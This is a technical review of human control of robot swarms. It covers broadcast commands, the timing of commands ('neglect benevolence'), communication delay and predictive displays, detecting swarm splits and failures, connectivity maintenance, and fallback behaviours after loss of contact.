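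Shahrokhi and colleagues then added three features to the basic controller and had 100 simulated particles push an object through a maze. A route planner allowed for the object sometimes moving the wrong way and penalised contact with walls. A repelling force steered the swarm around the front of the object so that the swarm did not push it backwards. A filter excluded particles that obstacles kept from reaching the object.

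| Method | Mean time ± standard deviation, 10 successful runs |
|---|---|
| Route planner alone | 367 ± 253 s |
| Planner and repelling force | 271 ± 267 s |
| Planner and filter | 245 ± 135 s |
| Shortest-path planner, repelling force and filter | 183 ± 179 s |
| All three features | 90 ± 35 s |

The full method was fastest, but its advantage over the version with a shortest-path planner could be due to chance, given how much the times vary. The evidence that the repelling force helps is stronger. Without it, the average time was 245 seconds instead of 90, and two of twelve runs failed. Adding particles beyond about 75 brought no benefit, because the extra ones could not reach the object.

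The hardware test used 100 kilobots on a 1.5 by 1.2 metre whiteboard, with eight floodlights around it and a camera above. The controller could only choose which light to turn on. In five successful runs, the kilobots delivered a hexagon in an average of 2,558 seconds, or about 43 minutes, with a standard deviation of 771 seconds. The last four successes were consecutive. But the five runs account for less than four of the more than 100 hours of trials the researchers describe.

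Other shapes were harder. A circle took 53 minutes and a square nearly two hours. A rectangle and three sizes of triangle failed in all nine attempts, although triangles had been among the easier shapes in simulation. The attempts failed when the object got stuck in a corner and needed turning, which the controller could not do.

The direction of the kilobots' signal also varied with their position on the board. The lights along the sides were 3 metres from the centre of the board, so two kilobots at opposite ends of its long midline would have headed for the same light in directions about 28 degrees apart. These converging paths probably squeezed the swarm slightly, even without the walls.

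### Poor measurements

One trapped robot can distort the measured mean and variance that the controller relies on. If 99 kilobots are packed together and one is stuck 1.2 metres away along one axis, the stuck robot adds about 143 square centimetres to the variance on that axis, compared with about 62 from the packed group. The variance might then never fall below the lower limit, and the controller would keep pushing the robots against the wall indefinitely. An earlier version of the object-pushing controller failed in 14% of trials because obstacles kept some particles from reaching the object. The filter avoids this by counting only robots in the same part of the maze as the object, but it needs a separate summary for each part. Late measurements also mislead the controller, as they do a human operator.

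Some tasks need much less information. *Harnessing swarms for directed migration of interacting active particles* (Calascibetta, Giraldi and Bec, 2025) simulated about 165 self-propelled particles that align with their neighbours. The aim was to move them to the right along a channel. A uniform field could line them up along the channel or across it, but could not make them go right rather than left. A simple rule applied the field across the channel to break up the flow when the mean heading pointed left, and along the channel when it pointed right.

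This rule needs only one bit of information, yet a controller trained by trial and error did no better than the rule when particles aligned weakly or strongly. At intermediate strengths, the trained controller did better by leaving the swarm alone whenever it was already heading in the right direction. Details such as how tightly the particles clustered never improved the result. Calascibetta and colleagues point out that a choice between three actions can use at most 1.58 bits. The evidence that the mean heading supplies the right bits comes from the simulations, not from this limit, and the simulations assumed perfect measurements.

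### Missing or unsuitable walls

In open water, there are no walls to push the robots against, and noise spreads the swarm permanently. But walls do not guarantee that a swarm can be gathered. *Tilt Automata* (Fekete, Friemel and colleagues, 2026) studies particles that slide in the commanded direction until they hit a wall. In some enclosures, no sequence of commands can gather them, because they get trapped in separate areas or keep moving without ever meeting. If particles start in every position, a computer can find a gathering sequence, or rule one out, in a reasonable time. If they start in only some positions, deciding whether they can be gathered is PSPACE-complete for mazes, so no known method stays fast as the maze grows.

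In *Reconfiguration of Externally Controlled Particles in Simple, Constructible Domains* (2026), Fekete, Friemel and colleagues design walled enclosures, with no free-standing obstacles, that allow shared commands to put a rectangular block of particles into any order. For an arbitrary enclosure without free-standing obstacles, deciding whether any particle can reach a given spot is still PSPACE-complete.

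Squeezing against a wall also requires robots that can safely touch it. If they must keep clear, a uniform command cannot take a swarm through a corridor narrower than the swarm, because the robots nearest the two walls need to move in opposite directions. *Per-Agent-Safe Navigation of Globally Driven Robot Collectives via Affine Field Design* (Jang, Ceron and Xiao, 2026) solves this with a field whose strength varies steadily across the swarm. In its model, robots attract and repel one another, and the local field strength sets how strongly each robot responds. Raising the field everywhere shrinks the swarm, while a slope in the field moves it.

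Three numbers describe this field on a flat surface, compared with 800 for separate commands to 400 robots. But the controller must also observe every robot's position, which takes 800 numbers, so the method reduces the bandwidth needed for commands but not for position reports. For 50 robots, the researchers predicted a minimum corridor width of 1.636 units. In simulations, the swarm got through at 1.68 but not at 1.67. Shrinking and moving the swarm both use the same limited field strength, so it slows down as the corridor approaches the minimum width. Jang and colleagues have not tested the method on hardware, and how a real field would set the forces between robots is unverified.

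*Swarm coordination of fish-like magnetic soft robots* (Mao, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a swarm that responds to a magnetic field that varies from place to place. The robots are 2 millimetres long and flap their tails as the field oscillates. When it oscillates near their natural frequency, each robot swims in the direction of the field's steady part at its own location. Eight electromagnets shape the steady part so that robots in different places swim in different directions. The swarm jammed against a set of obstacles when the steady part was uniform, but spread out and passed through the gaps when it varied. The researchers also gathered the robots on a lesion in a stomach removed from the body, and steered them through cloudy liquid using ultrasound images.

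Magnetic forces between robots can change the distance between them even in a uniform field. Fernández Seguel and Maass (2025), in *Modeling and Control of Magnetic Forces between Microrobots*, simulated two magnetic robots on a flat surface. The force between them is proportional to 1 − 3cos²ψ, where ψ is the angle between the field and the line joining the robots. The robots attract each other most strongly when ψ is 0°, repel each other most strongly at 90°, and do neither at about 54.7°.

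This is harder with more robots, because one field makes a different angle with each pair. For three robots in an equilateral triangle, the forces between the pairs add up to a net attraction under any field parallel to the surface, so no such field can spread them out. According to the same model, a field at right angles to the surface would make all three pairs repel.

### Robots that respond differently

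Differences in how robots respond to the same signal can help or hinder control. If one robot completes 90% of each commanded movement and another 110%, telling both to drive 10 metres forward changes the gap between them by 2 metres. Driving back reverses the change, so straight-line commands alone give little extra control. When robots can also turn, the result depends on the order of driving and turning, and a planner can use this to shape the whole group's movement.

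In *One Ring to Rule Them All*, Arias, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated robots that varied over this range and planned shared commands that steered them around obstacles to a common target. Their hardware test used one small car, which did not follow the path planned in advance, so they kept replanning from its measured position. The test therefore gives little evidence that a whole group would follow one broadcast.

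Shahrokhi and colleagues warn that noise cancels the benefit of such differences beyond a few tens of robots. Making groups that differ from one another may be more practical. *Technology Roadmap of Micro/Nanorobots* describes two microscopic swarms, one of nickel rods and one of iron oxide particles, that change shape differently in the same magnetic field, so an operator can control their shapes independently.

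## Deciding when to command and when to wait

A flock is badly disordered just after it receives an order to go north, because each robot has turned by its own mistaken estimate and the averaging has hardly begun. Another order at that moment adds new errors before the old ones have cancelled out. Delaying a command can therefore improve a swarm's performance, because the swarm's state is still evolving. Walker and colleagues introduced the term "neglect benevolence" for this property.

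When an operator leaves a swarm alone, its performance can rise before it falls. If a flock takes 20 seconds to agree on a heading and two minutes to leave the search area, its operator should leave it alone for at least 20 seconds but less than two minutes. Neglect tolerance, by contrast, assumes that neglect only makes performance worse, which would mean the operator should return to each robot as soon as possible.

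### A worked example

Suppose two numbers describe a swarm's formation, and each approaches its goal at a speed proportional to the distance left. The slow number has a rate of 0.1 per second, about the rate at which a chain of ten robots settles its slowest disagreement, and the fast one has a rate of 1 per second. The swarm is moving towards one goal when the operator learns of a new one.

| | Rate | Start | Old goal | New goal |
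|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow number | 0.1 per second | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Fast number | 1 per second | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If the operator switches to the new goal at once, the slow number's distance from it shrinks as 10e^(−0.1t) and reaches 0.1 after 10 × ln 100, or about 46 seconds. The fast number takes ln 50, or about 3.9 seconds, to get that close, so the finishing time depends on the slow one.

If the operator waits, the slow number follows −10 + 20e^(−0.1t) towards the old goal and passes through 0, its new target, after 10 × ln 2, or 6.9 seconds. If the operator switches to the new goal at that moment, the slow number stays at 0. The fast number then takes 3.9 seconds to settle, so the swarm finishes at about 10.8 seconds.

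Waiting works here because the old goal lies beyond the new one. The slow number is still moving at 1 unit a second when it reaches 0, but a command aimed at 0 slows it as it gets close.

| Time of switch | Slow number at the switch | Swarm within 0.1 of the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 | 46.1 s |
| 5 s | 2.1 | 35.6 s |
| 6.5 s | 0.4 | 21.3 s |
| 6.9 s | 0 | 10.8 s |
| 7.5 s | −0.6 | 24.6 s |
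| 10 s | −2.6 | 42.7 s |
| 20 s | −7.3 | 62.9 s |

Missing the best moment to switch by half a second roughly doubles the finishing time. Any switch before 6.9 seconds is still better than switching immediately, but a switch after about 11 seconds is worse. An operator who is unsure of the timing should therefore lean towards switching early.

Waiting doesn't help with every new goal. If the new goal for the slow number were 20 instead of 0, the old command would be moving it away from that goal. Switching at once would again take 46 seconds, and waiting 6.9 seconds first would raise the total to about 60 seconds.

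### What the proof covers

*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) formally defines the property and proves that it exists for a class of linear systems. *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Sycara, 2016) describes the class as all stable linear time-invariant systems. In a linear system, doubling every distance from the goal doubles every speed. The system is time-invariant if its rules and links stay the same, and stable if the swarm settles under a constant command.

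The definition of neglect benevolence uses the swarm's dynamics, one possible command, a set of goal states and a measure of performance, such as the time to reach the goal. A state is neglect benevolent if giving the command in that state leads to worse performance than giving it later. A system is neglect benevolent if it has at least one such state, so proving that a system has the property does not show that waiting usually helps.

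Running the old command's motion backwards from the new goal for s seconds gives such a state. An operator who starts there and waits s seconds finds the swarm exactly on the new goal. If the operator switches at once, each number is still off after s seconds by the distance between its old and new goals multiplied by 1 − e^(−λs), where λ is its rate. The slow number in the example starts in such a state. After 6.9 seconds, switching at once leaves it 5 units away, while waiting leaves it at 0.

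A real flock only partly fits these conditions. Its links change as the robots move, so it is not time-invariant, and a broken link can split it permanently. The reason to wait is often different too. In the worked example, waiting helps because the old command happens to move the swarm towards the new goal, whereas a flock that has just turned needs time to recover from its last command.

Nagavalli and colleagues also gave an algorithm for finding the best time to give the command. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) describes the algorithm as complex and says it has to compute how long the swarm would take to converge for different command times. In one of Sycara's examples of robots changing formation in a room, a command at 10.0 seconds came too early, and the best time was 20.6 seconds. In another, an immediate command split the swarm and only four robots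 reached the goal, but all of them reached it when the command was delayed. Sycara also says that a swarm can meet some deadlines only if the command comes late. In the worked example, meeting a 20-second deadline requires a switch between about 6.6 and 7.3 seconds.

Thome (2014) demonstrated the effect on small wheeled robots called TurtleBots and reported it in a student poster, *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, which has the same title as the 2014 paper. Software calculated when to send the robots from a square formation to a line. Thome calls the demonstration successful but gives no times, so the poster shows that the method can run on real robots but not how much time it saves.

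The calculation needs an accurate estimate of the swarm's state. If the operator's computer estimates the slow number as 0 when it is 1, the swarm finishes at about 29 seconds instead of 10.8. Delay also matters, because the command has to arrive at the right moment. With a 5-second delay, the operator would send it at 1.9 seconds. With a 10-second delay, it cannot arrive in time, and the swarm would finish at 42.7 seconds even if the operator sent the command immediately.

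### Whether people can find the right moment

Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, tested whether people can judge the timing without doing the calculation. Participants watched a simulated swarm move from random positions towards one formation and chose when to send it to another, aiming for it to complete the new formation as early as possible. The researchers compared each choice with the calculated best time and found that people could learn to approximate it. Li, Nam and colleagues (2018), in *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms*, add that participants in the 2015 study almost always responded before the best time.

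Acting early may not have been a serious mistake. In the worked example, acting too early loses at most the time that waiting would have saved, while acting too late can lose more. People may also have acted early to avoid missing the moment altogether, or because they found it uncomfortable to do nothing.

Formation changes are hard to read by eye. Sycara points out that people recognise a group partly by its members moving together, and robots changing formation move in different directions. An aided display improved performance. The 2015 paper describes the display as showing consensus variables, the values on which the robots are trying to agree, while Walker describes it as adding the robots' velocities and headings to their positions. Either way, it gave people information about where the swarm was going that they would otherwise have had to infer from successive positions.

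### Planning several commands at once

Many missions need a series of behaviours, such as gathering to pass through a gap and then spreading out again. The timing of each switch affects which behaviour should come next. *Automated Sequencing of Swarm Behaviors for Supervisory Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Chakraborty and Sycara, 2017) simplifies the problem by fixing the switching times in advance. Its search algorithm finds the best sequence from a library of behaviours whenever one exists. A faster version finds a sequence within a known margin of the best.

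*On Time-Optimal Behavior Scheduling of Robotic Swarms for Achieving Multiple Goals* (2017) uses software to choose both the swarm's behaviours and their durations when the swarm must reach several intermediate goals, in any order, before a final one. The durations are only locally optimal, meaning that small changes would not improve them, and the order of goals is within a known margin of the best. According to a thesis abstract from Carnegie Mellon University, choosing both meant restricting the library to consensus-based behaviours.

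Li and colleagues tested the method with fixed times on 21 people. Participants planned a route for ten simulated robots past obstacles by listing behaviours and the duration of each. Eleven could instead enter only the durations and let software choose the best behaviours. Each person had up to four minutes on each of 12 maps, and could keep improving a plan after it worked.

People with access to the software used it for only 25% of their plans. The groups did not differ significantly in path length (p = 0.44) or completion time (p = 0.62), and those without the aid rated the system slightly more usable (p = 0.07). Among trials that ended in success, people who had used the aid found their first working plan after 139 seconds on average, compared with 158 seconds for the unaided group (p = 0.06). Frequent users produced shorter paths, but they chose to use the aid often, so they may simply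 have been better at the task. (The paper gives completion rates of about 25% in one sentence and 75% in the next. The two figures for each group add up to 100%, so one set is presumably the share of maps that people failed to complete.)

The aid left people the harder part of the task, which was choosing durations before they saw the swarm move. People had misjudged timing in the 2015 study. The software also took up to 8 seconds to respond, and if the durations were too short to reach the goal, it could leave the swarm stuck behind an obstacle. Li and colleagues suggest that people may prefer to switch behaviours as the swarm moves. On a link with a long delay, though, planning ahead may be the only way to switch on time.

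### A ten-second delay in each direction

Walker and colleagues studied timing under delay with 21 people from the Pittsburgh area. Participants had ten minutes of training, and each guided a flock of forty simulated robots through three missions in random order. One mission had no delay, one had a 10-second delay each way, and one had the same delay plus a predictive display, which showed where the robots should be when a command reached them rather than where they were last seen.

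Each map had 40 hidden targets in six regions. Participants had a worksheet listing the approximate number of targets in each region, but the screen did not show the region boundaries. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it at once, each from within 4 metres, so a scattered swarm could drive over targets without finding them.

| Average per mission | No delay | Delay | Delay with predictive display |
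|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |
| Coverage of the richest region | 1.47 m²/s | 0.98 m²/s | 1.24 m²/s |
| Commands sent | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
| Connectivity | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

Delay significantly reduced the number of targets found (p = 0.021) and the coverage of the richest region (p = 0.007). With the predictive display, neither measure differed significantly from the mission without delay (p = 0.467 and 0.196), and Walker and colleagues concluded that the display removed the harm. Going by the averages, it recovered about two-thirds of the lost targets and half of the lost coverage. With only 21 people, the lack of a significant difference does not show that the recovery was complete. In his dissertation, Walker later wrote that people found significantly more targets with the display than without it, but the 2012 paper reports no test of that difference.

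People sent fewer commands under delay (p = 0.028), apparently because they waited to see what each one did. The swarm was also better connected (p < 0.001). Walker and colleagues took this as evidence of neglect benevolence, since longer gaps between commands gave the robots' headings more time to settle.

Waiting was associated with better connectivity, but people found the most targets in the missions with the most commands and the lowest connectivity. Delay also both made people wait and gave them an outdated picture of the swarm. An experiment that imposed a minimum gap between commands, with no delay, would show whether waiting itself helps. Walker's dissertation describes the study as showing that people who commanded often performed worse, but the published figures show this for connectivity and not for targets found.

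Operators also had to decide when to switch on the spacing rules, which hold the flock together but disturb the averaging of headings. Walker and colleagues split the missions into three equal groups by how often operators followed a heading command with the spacing rules. Missions where they did this most often had better connectivity (p = 0.043) but larger heading errors (p = 0.011). Where they did it least often, more headings reached consensus (74%, p < 0.001), but six or more robots together covered less ground (p = 0.040).

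The groups did not differ in the number of targets found, and Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*, call the two strategies equally successful. People did not generally wait for feedback before using the spacing rules. Under delay, only 27% of these commands came more than 20 seconds after the heading command, and 30% with the predictive display. Operators may be able to predict that a flock will scatter without seeing it happen.

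### How the predictive display works, and when it fails

To compensate for the 20-second round trip, the display shows each robot's forecast position 10 metres ahead of its reported one, in a straight line.

The forecast stops when a command already on its way will take effect, because the old headings no longer apply after that. If the operator sent a command 3 seconds ago, it will arrive in 7 seconds, so the forecast extends only 17 seconds beyond the last report.

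Straight-line forecasts are accurate once a flock has settled but poor just after it has turned. If a robot reports a heading 60 degrees off the common one and corrects it immediately afterwards, then after 10 metres of travel the forecast is wrong by 2 × 10 × sin 30°, or 10 metres. If the heading is only 10 degrees off, the error is 1.7 metres. The display therefore works better for an operator who waits until the headings agree.

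A forecast of the mean position has the same weakness. With heading errors of 60 degrees, the average of the robots' unit heading vectors has a length of 0.58, so the middle of the swarm would move only 5.8 metres in 20 seconds if every robot travelled in a straight line. If the robots soon agree on a heading, the middle moves nearly 10 metres.

Other errors come from the data. If a robot reports a heading 30 degrees from its true one, its forecast position is about 5 metres out. The computer can instead work out the heading from two reported positions if they are far enough apart. With position errors of 1 metre in each direction, two positions 10 metres apart give the heading to within about 8 degrees, while two positions 1 metre apart give almost no information about it. An error in the estimated round-trip delay matters less at this speed, because each second of error shifts the forecast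 by half a metre. The forecast also cannot account for obstacles, stopped robots or the effect of the spacing rules.

Walker suggests accounting for the robots' interactions in the forecast, and perhaps showing the forecast mean and spread instead of forty separate positions. The operator's computer could run the robots' own averaging rule forward from the last report. The forecast would still omit the errors that each robot will make on the next command, so it should show a range of possible positions. Longer delays widen that range. On Mars, even the shortest delay of 3 minutes each way would mean forecasting 180 metres of travel at this speed, almost twice the width of the experiment's search area.

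### Why frequent commands helped in one experiment

Fewer commands were associated with better connectivity in the latency experiment but worse connectivity in the bandwidth experiment. The commands differed between the two experiments, so these results do not necessarily conflict.

Participants in the latency experiment could only choose a heading for the whole flock. Every heading command made all forty robots turn with new errors, which drove neighbours apart. Participants in the bandwidth experiment clicked points instead. Nunnally and colleagues observed that those who clicked frequently tended to click near the middle of the swarm, which draws the robots together.

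Suppose two robots are 6 metres apart, too far to communicate, and the operator clicks halfway between them. If both turn correctly, they are back within 4 metres after 2 seconds. They meet after 6 seconds and then, unless their headings have changed, drive apart, reaching their original separation at 12 seconds. The operator therefore has to repeat a gathering command, which may be why frequent clicks were associated with good connectivity. If the operator clicks a point 50 metres away, the robots' intended paths converge at an angle of only about 7 degrees, much less than their heading errors.

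The closest equivalent in the latency experiment was the spacing rules, and using them more was also associated with better connectivity. Both experiments therefore indicate that gathering the swarm helps keep it connected. Commands that gather the swarm can come sooner than commands that turn the whole swarm, which usually need time to settle.

The two studies also measured connectivity differently. Nunnally and colleagues averaged it over the trial and counted only the largest connected group. Walker and colleagues recorded it at the end of each heading command, so swarms with longer gaps between commands had more time to settle before the measurement. They do not mention restricting the measure to the largest group, and if it covered the whole swarm, one lost robot would have reduced it to zero. Either difference could account for part of the conflict.

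Waiting was not always good for connectivity, either. In the low-bandwidth condition, where people also sent fewer commands, the swarm was less connected. While people waited for reports, they could not gather robots that were drifting apart.

Connectivity is also a poor measure of task success. Suppose forty robots are packed together and all linked, which gives a connectivity of 40. With a sensing range of 4 metres, they sweep a strip 8 metres wide and cover 4 square metres a second. If they split into six groups of six or seven and search separate strips, their connectivity falls to zero, but they cover 24 square metres a second and each group is still large enough to register a target. The groups would be harder to command and might not find each other again, so the operator has to weigh search speed against control.

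A tightly linked swarm may also respond less to what a few of its members sense. *Excess of Social Behavior Reduces the Capacity to Respond to Perturbations* (2015) found that a swarm in a standard model of collective motion became less responsive to local disturbances once social interaction passed a threshold.

### A rule for waiting

None of these studies tested a complete rule for when to send the next command, but their results suggest one. The numbers below assume a 10-second delay each way, a speed of 0.5 metres a second, and a flock that takes 10 seconds to agree on a heading.

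1. Add the round-trip delay to the time the flock needs to settle. Here the total is 30 seconds, because the command takes 10 seconds to arrive, the flock takes 10 to settle, and the report of the result takes 10 to return. Before then, the operator is judging the command on a swarm that has not finished responding to it. Test runs can supply the settling time. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* suggests judging readiness from the time since the last command, how accurately the swarm is following its heading and how well it is holding together.
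2. Work out what the wait costs. If the operator sends a correction after 30 seconds, it arrives at 40, so the flock has spent 30 seconds on the wrong heading and travelled 15 metres. An 11-degree error takes it 2.9 metres sideways, and a 60-degree error takes it 13 metres. If reports already show a large error that most of the flock shares, the operator should correct it without waiting for the rest to agree.
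3. Leave small errors alone. If a new command typically misses by about 11 degrees, as with 30 robots and 60-degree errors, correcting a 5-degree error is more likely to make the heading worse than better.
4. When the goal changes, check whether the swarm is already moving towards the new one. If it is, time the command to arrive as the swarm passes closest, which means sending it 10 seconds earlier. If the best moment is hard to judge, send it slightly early. If the swarm is moving away, send the command at once. The operator can also attach a starting time or place to a command and send it well in advance, provided that the robots' clocks or position estimates are good enough.
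5. Check for hazards before waiting. A command sent now reaches the robots when they are 10 metres past their displayed positions, and one sent after a 30-second wait reaches them 25 metres past. The full wait is safe only if the way is clear for more than 25 metres. If a hazard is less than 10 metres ahead on the screen, the robots have to avoid it themselves, because no command can arrive in time.
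6. Set a limit on waiting. If the headings still disagree after about twice the usual settling time, the flock has probably split, and more waiting will not help.

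## Detecting a split or silent swarm and regaining control

When waiting no longer helps, the operator has to find out what went wrong. A robot that has stopped reporting may be out of range or broken, or it may still be following every order but unable to report because its transmitter has failed.

### Telling the failures apart

Each common failure resembles something else, but a query or a small test command can usually separate them.

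| Failure | What the operator sees | What else looks the same | Query or test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The swarm splits | Several robots stop reporting and the count falls | Several breakdowns at once | Ask the remaining robots whom they still hear, and where they last heard the others |
| The operator's link dies | All reports stop | The whole swarm breaks down, or only its transmitter does | Try a second radio, then order a turn that a camera or another vehicle can see |
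| Data go stale | A plausible picture ignores commands | The robots have stopped | Send a new number and ask for it back with a fresh, timed position |
| A robot misreports its position | Its position doesn't fit its neighbours' measurements | A neighbour's range sensor is faulty | Ask three neighbours that are not in a line for their distances to it |
| The group agrees on a wrong direction | Headings match and progress looks steady | The swarm is on course | Check its position against a known landmark |

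The number exposes stale data because a stored report cannot contain a number the operator has just sent. But one missing answer proves little. If a link loses 20% of messages each way, only 64% of queries get an answer, and three in a row go unanswered about 5% of the time.

Alarms for missing reports also need a delay. Suppose 30 robots report every two seconds and the link loses 20% of reports at random. An alarm after three missed reports in a row would go off falsely about 350 times an hour, while one after seven would do so about once every two hours. Seven missed reports take 14 seconds, during which a robot moving at 0.5 metres a second travels 7 metres. Real losses often come in bursts, so the operator may have to wait longer.

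A wrong direction caused by a shared localisation bias is the hardest failure to spot. Driving the flock out and back can miss it, because if every compass is off by 10 degrees, both legs rotate equally and the flock still returns to its starting point. The same test does reveal a current, since one of 0.05 metres a second would leave the flock 10 metres downstream after 50 metres out and 50 back. To find the compass error, the operator needs a landmark at the far end.

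### How gaps in the picture affect operators

Patel, Sonar and Pinciroli (2021), in *On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction*, studied operators whose screens updated only at intervals. They called this information loss and measured it in seconds between video frames. In a pilot study, 20 students each used simulated robots to move three objects to a goal. Each student did this six times, with gaps from 0 to 2.5 seconds.

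A gap of half a second did not significantly change completion time, but gaps of a second or more lengthened it. People gave about the same number of commands but waited longer between them (p < 0.001). Two people stopped at the longest gaps, and eleven others said 2.5 seconds was the limit of their patience.

The same people then worked in ten pairs, moving six objects with nine robots. Each pair did four runs, in which each partner's screen had a gap of either 0.25 or 2.25 seconds. The table ranks the four conditions from each person's point of view.

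| Measure | Both 0.25 s | Own 0.25 s, partner 2.25 s | Own 2.25 s, partner 0.25 s | Both 2.25 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken (p = 0.008) | Shortest | Tied | Tied | Longest |
| How unstable and complex the situation seemed (p < 0.001) | Least | Third | Second | Most |
| Knowing what the robots were doing (p < 0.001) | Best | Second | Worst | Third |
| Trust in the system (p < 0.001) | Highest | Second | Third | Lowest |
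| Effort and frustration (p < 0.001) | Lowest | Third | Second | Highest |

People with a slow picture ranked their knowledge of the robots lower when their partner had a fast picture than when their partner's was also slow. In the mixed pairs, the partners also differed significantly in effort and on most measures of trust. Patel and colleagues concluded that the person with the slow picture drops out of the loop. The partners' understanding of each other's intentions didn't differ significantly, probably because they could communicate without delay.

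These are rankings of people's own ratings, so they don't show how large the differences were. The study is good evidence that a choppy picture makes the work slower and harder, but it didn't include a hidden split or a false report, so it doesn't show whether people can still diagnose a failure.

### How a swarm can check its own size and connectivity

The robots can do some of this checking themselves. They can count themselves by averaging a marker that is 1 on one robot and 0 on the rest, as described earlier for summaries. But if 30 robots have already settled on an average of 1/30 and then split into groups of 20 and 10, both groups keep reporting 30, so the robots have to restart the count regularly. If the marker robot is in the larger group, that group counts 20 after a restart, while the other group gets an average of zero and has to choose a new marker robot.

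Alternatively, each robot can broadcast its identity and a fresh sequence number for the others to relay. If the identity and sequence number take one byte each, 30 robots that each relay 30 entries send a total of 14,400 bits per check. This is more than the 9,600 bits needed for 20 rounds of averaging a two-byte marker, but it also shows which robots are missing.

A count reveals a split only after it has happened. To get a warning beforehand, the robots can estimate connectivity, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, by measuring how quickly differences between their values shrink. Suppose robots A, B and C form a chain and start with the values 2, −2 and 0, which sum to zero. In each round, every robot adds to its own value a quarter of its total difference from its neighbours. A's value falls from 2 to 1, then to 0.625, 0.438 and 0.320. Dividing the fraction lost in each round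 by a quarter gives estimates of 2, 1.5, 1.2 and 1.07, which approach the true value of 1. The estimates improve because the faster-shrinking patterns of difference die out first, leaving the one whose rate of shrinkage the eigenvalue determines.

This method, called power iteration, is slowest when the warning matters most. In a chain of 30 robots, the next pattern takes about 360 rounds to shrink to 5% of the one being measured, if the two start equal. With two-byte values, those rounds require over 170,000 bits and, at one round every two seconds, take 12 minutes. Varadharajan, Adams and Beltrame (2019), in *Failure-Tolerant Connectivity Maintenance for Robot Swarms*, call such estimates very brittle in noise because they take so long.

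Capelli, Fouad and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Connectivity Maintenance with Time Delays using Control Barrier Functions*, instead had robots relay their relative positions to the whole group, so that each could build the full matrix. For 30 robots, with two two-byte coordinates per relative position, one update takes about 28,800 bits. This grows with the square of the number of robots and reaches nearly 3 million bits for 300.

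With either method, a group that has split off measures only its own network. Twenty tightly linked robots can report excellent connectivity just after losing the other ten, so the operator also needs a count of the robots.

### Motion rules that keep the network connected

The simplest rule is to keep every existing link, which *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) classes as conservative. The rule needs only local measurements but restricts movement a lot. If 30 robots with a 4-metre range start with every pair linked, no two may ever be more than 4 metres apart, even though they could form a chain 116 metres long and still be connected as a whole. *Connectivity Maintenance* (2020) found in simulation that a rule for keeping the whole network connected covered an area better than keeping every link.

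Capelli and colleagues enforce the looser rule by limiting how far the eigenvalue may fall per second to the amount by which it exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, an eigenvalue of 0.5 may fall by at most 0.2 a second, and one of 0.3 may not fall at all. Each robot then takes the permitted velocity closest to its desired velocity. The threshold reduces the swarm's mobility. If links count as either 1 or 0, a threshold of 0.3 rules out any chain of more than five robots.

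In tests with real robots, the eigenvalue dropped below the threshold because the robots were using old positions. Capelli and colleagues corrected for this by adding twice the top speed times the delay to each link's measured length, which is the most two robots could have moved apart in that time. At a top speed of 0.5 metres a second, a 2-second delay adds 2 metres, which halves a 4-metre range. If the robots calculate distances from position estimates that may each be off by a metre, they need another 2 metres of margin, which leaves no usable range.

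Preserving links doesn't restore a network that has already split, because the eigenvalue stays at zero until the groups are back in range. *Connectivity Maintenance and Recovery for Multi-Robot Motion Planning* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) adds a rule that draws separated robots together. In simulations with 4 to 12 robots and obstacles covering 20% of the area, the swarm was connected 96–100% of the time with the rule and 49–61% without it. With ten robots, the average completion time rose from 52.4 to 55.0 seconds and the share reaching their goals fell from 95% to 86%, though results varied widely between runs.

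The method assumes that every robot knows where all the others are, including those out of contact. In the hardware test, a tracking system and a central computer provided these positions. A robot following such a rule may also stop short of its goal to keep a communication link, and an operator could mistake this for a lost command.

Varadharajan and colleagues avoid using the eigenvalue by building chains of relay robots, with spare links, from a base robot to each target. When a relay fails, the robots on both sides of the gap move towards each other. In simulation, the swarm still reached its targets when up to 70% of the relays failed.

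### What robots should do when they lose contact

A robot that has lost contact with its operator or group can hold its position, return to base, try to regroup, or continue its last order. Each option suits some situations but is dangerous in others.

| Rule | Where it is safest | Where it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | A ground robot in a quiet building during a short outage | A drone with a low battery, or a robot in the path of a fire |
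| Return | A drone with working navigation and a clear route | Jamming that has also cut off satellite positioning |
| Regroup | A stray whose swarm follows a known route in open space | A hazard between the stray and the swarm |
| Continue | A search with a fixed end inside an area known to be clear | An order to travel north with no stopping point |

In *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026), a faulty drone flies back if it can still navigate and otherwise makes an emergency landing. Each drone returns at its own height so that the drones don't collide if they all come back at once.

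A regrouping robot has to work out where to look. *A Case Study in Recovery of Drones using Discrete-Event Systems* (2026) considers a drone that has lost a swarm patrolling four zones in a loop. If the drone resumes the patrol at the swarm's speed, it never closes the gap. If a lap takes four minutes, the drone will meet the swarm within four minutes by waiting in one zone, or within two by patrolling in the opposite direction. The case study used waiting. Kolling and colleagues note that the proofs for one standard meeting method require robots to know their neighbours' positions and to have no obstacles in the way. If the operator can still reach every robot, commands near the centre may regroup the swarm instead.

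A robot that stops in a radio dead spot can lose contact permanently. In *A Communication-Efficient Digital Twin Framework for PSO-Based Swarm Navigation and Obstacle Avoidance* (2024), drones that lose contact keep using the last information they received, and move at random if they would otherwise stop. Random movement is a slow way to cross a large dead spot, since 100 random one-metre steps typically take a robot only about 10 metres from where it started.

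Designers can also combine rules. In *Long-term area coverage and radio relay positioning using swarms of UAVs* (2018), a detached drone continues towards less-visited areas, where it may meet the swarm again, and flies back to base if it doesn't.

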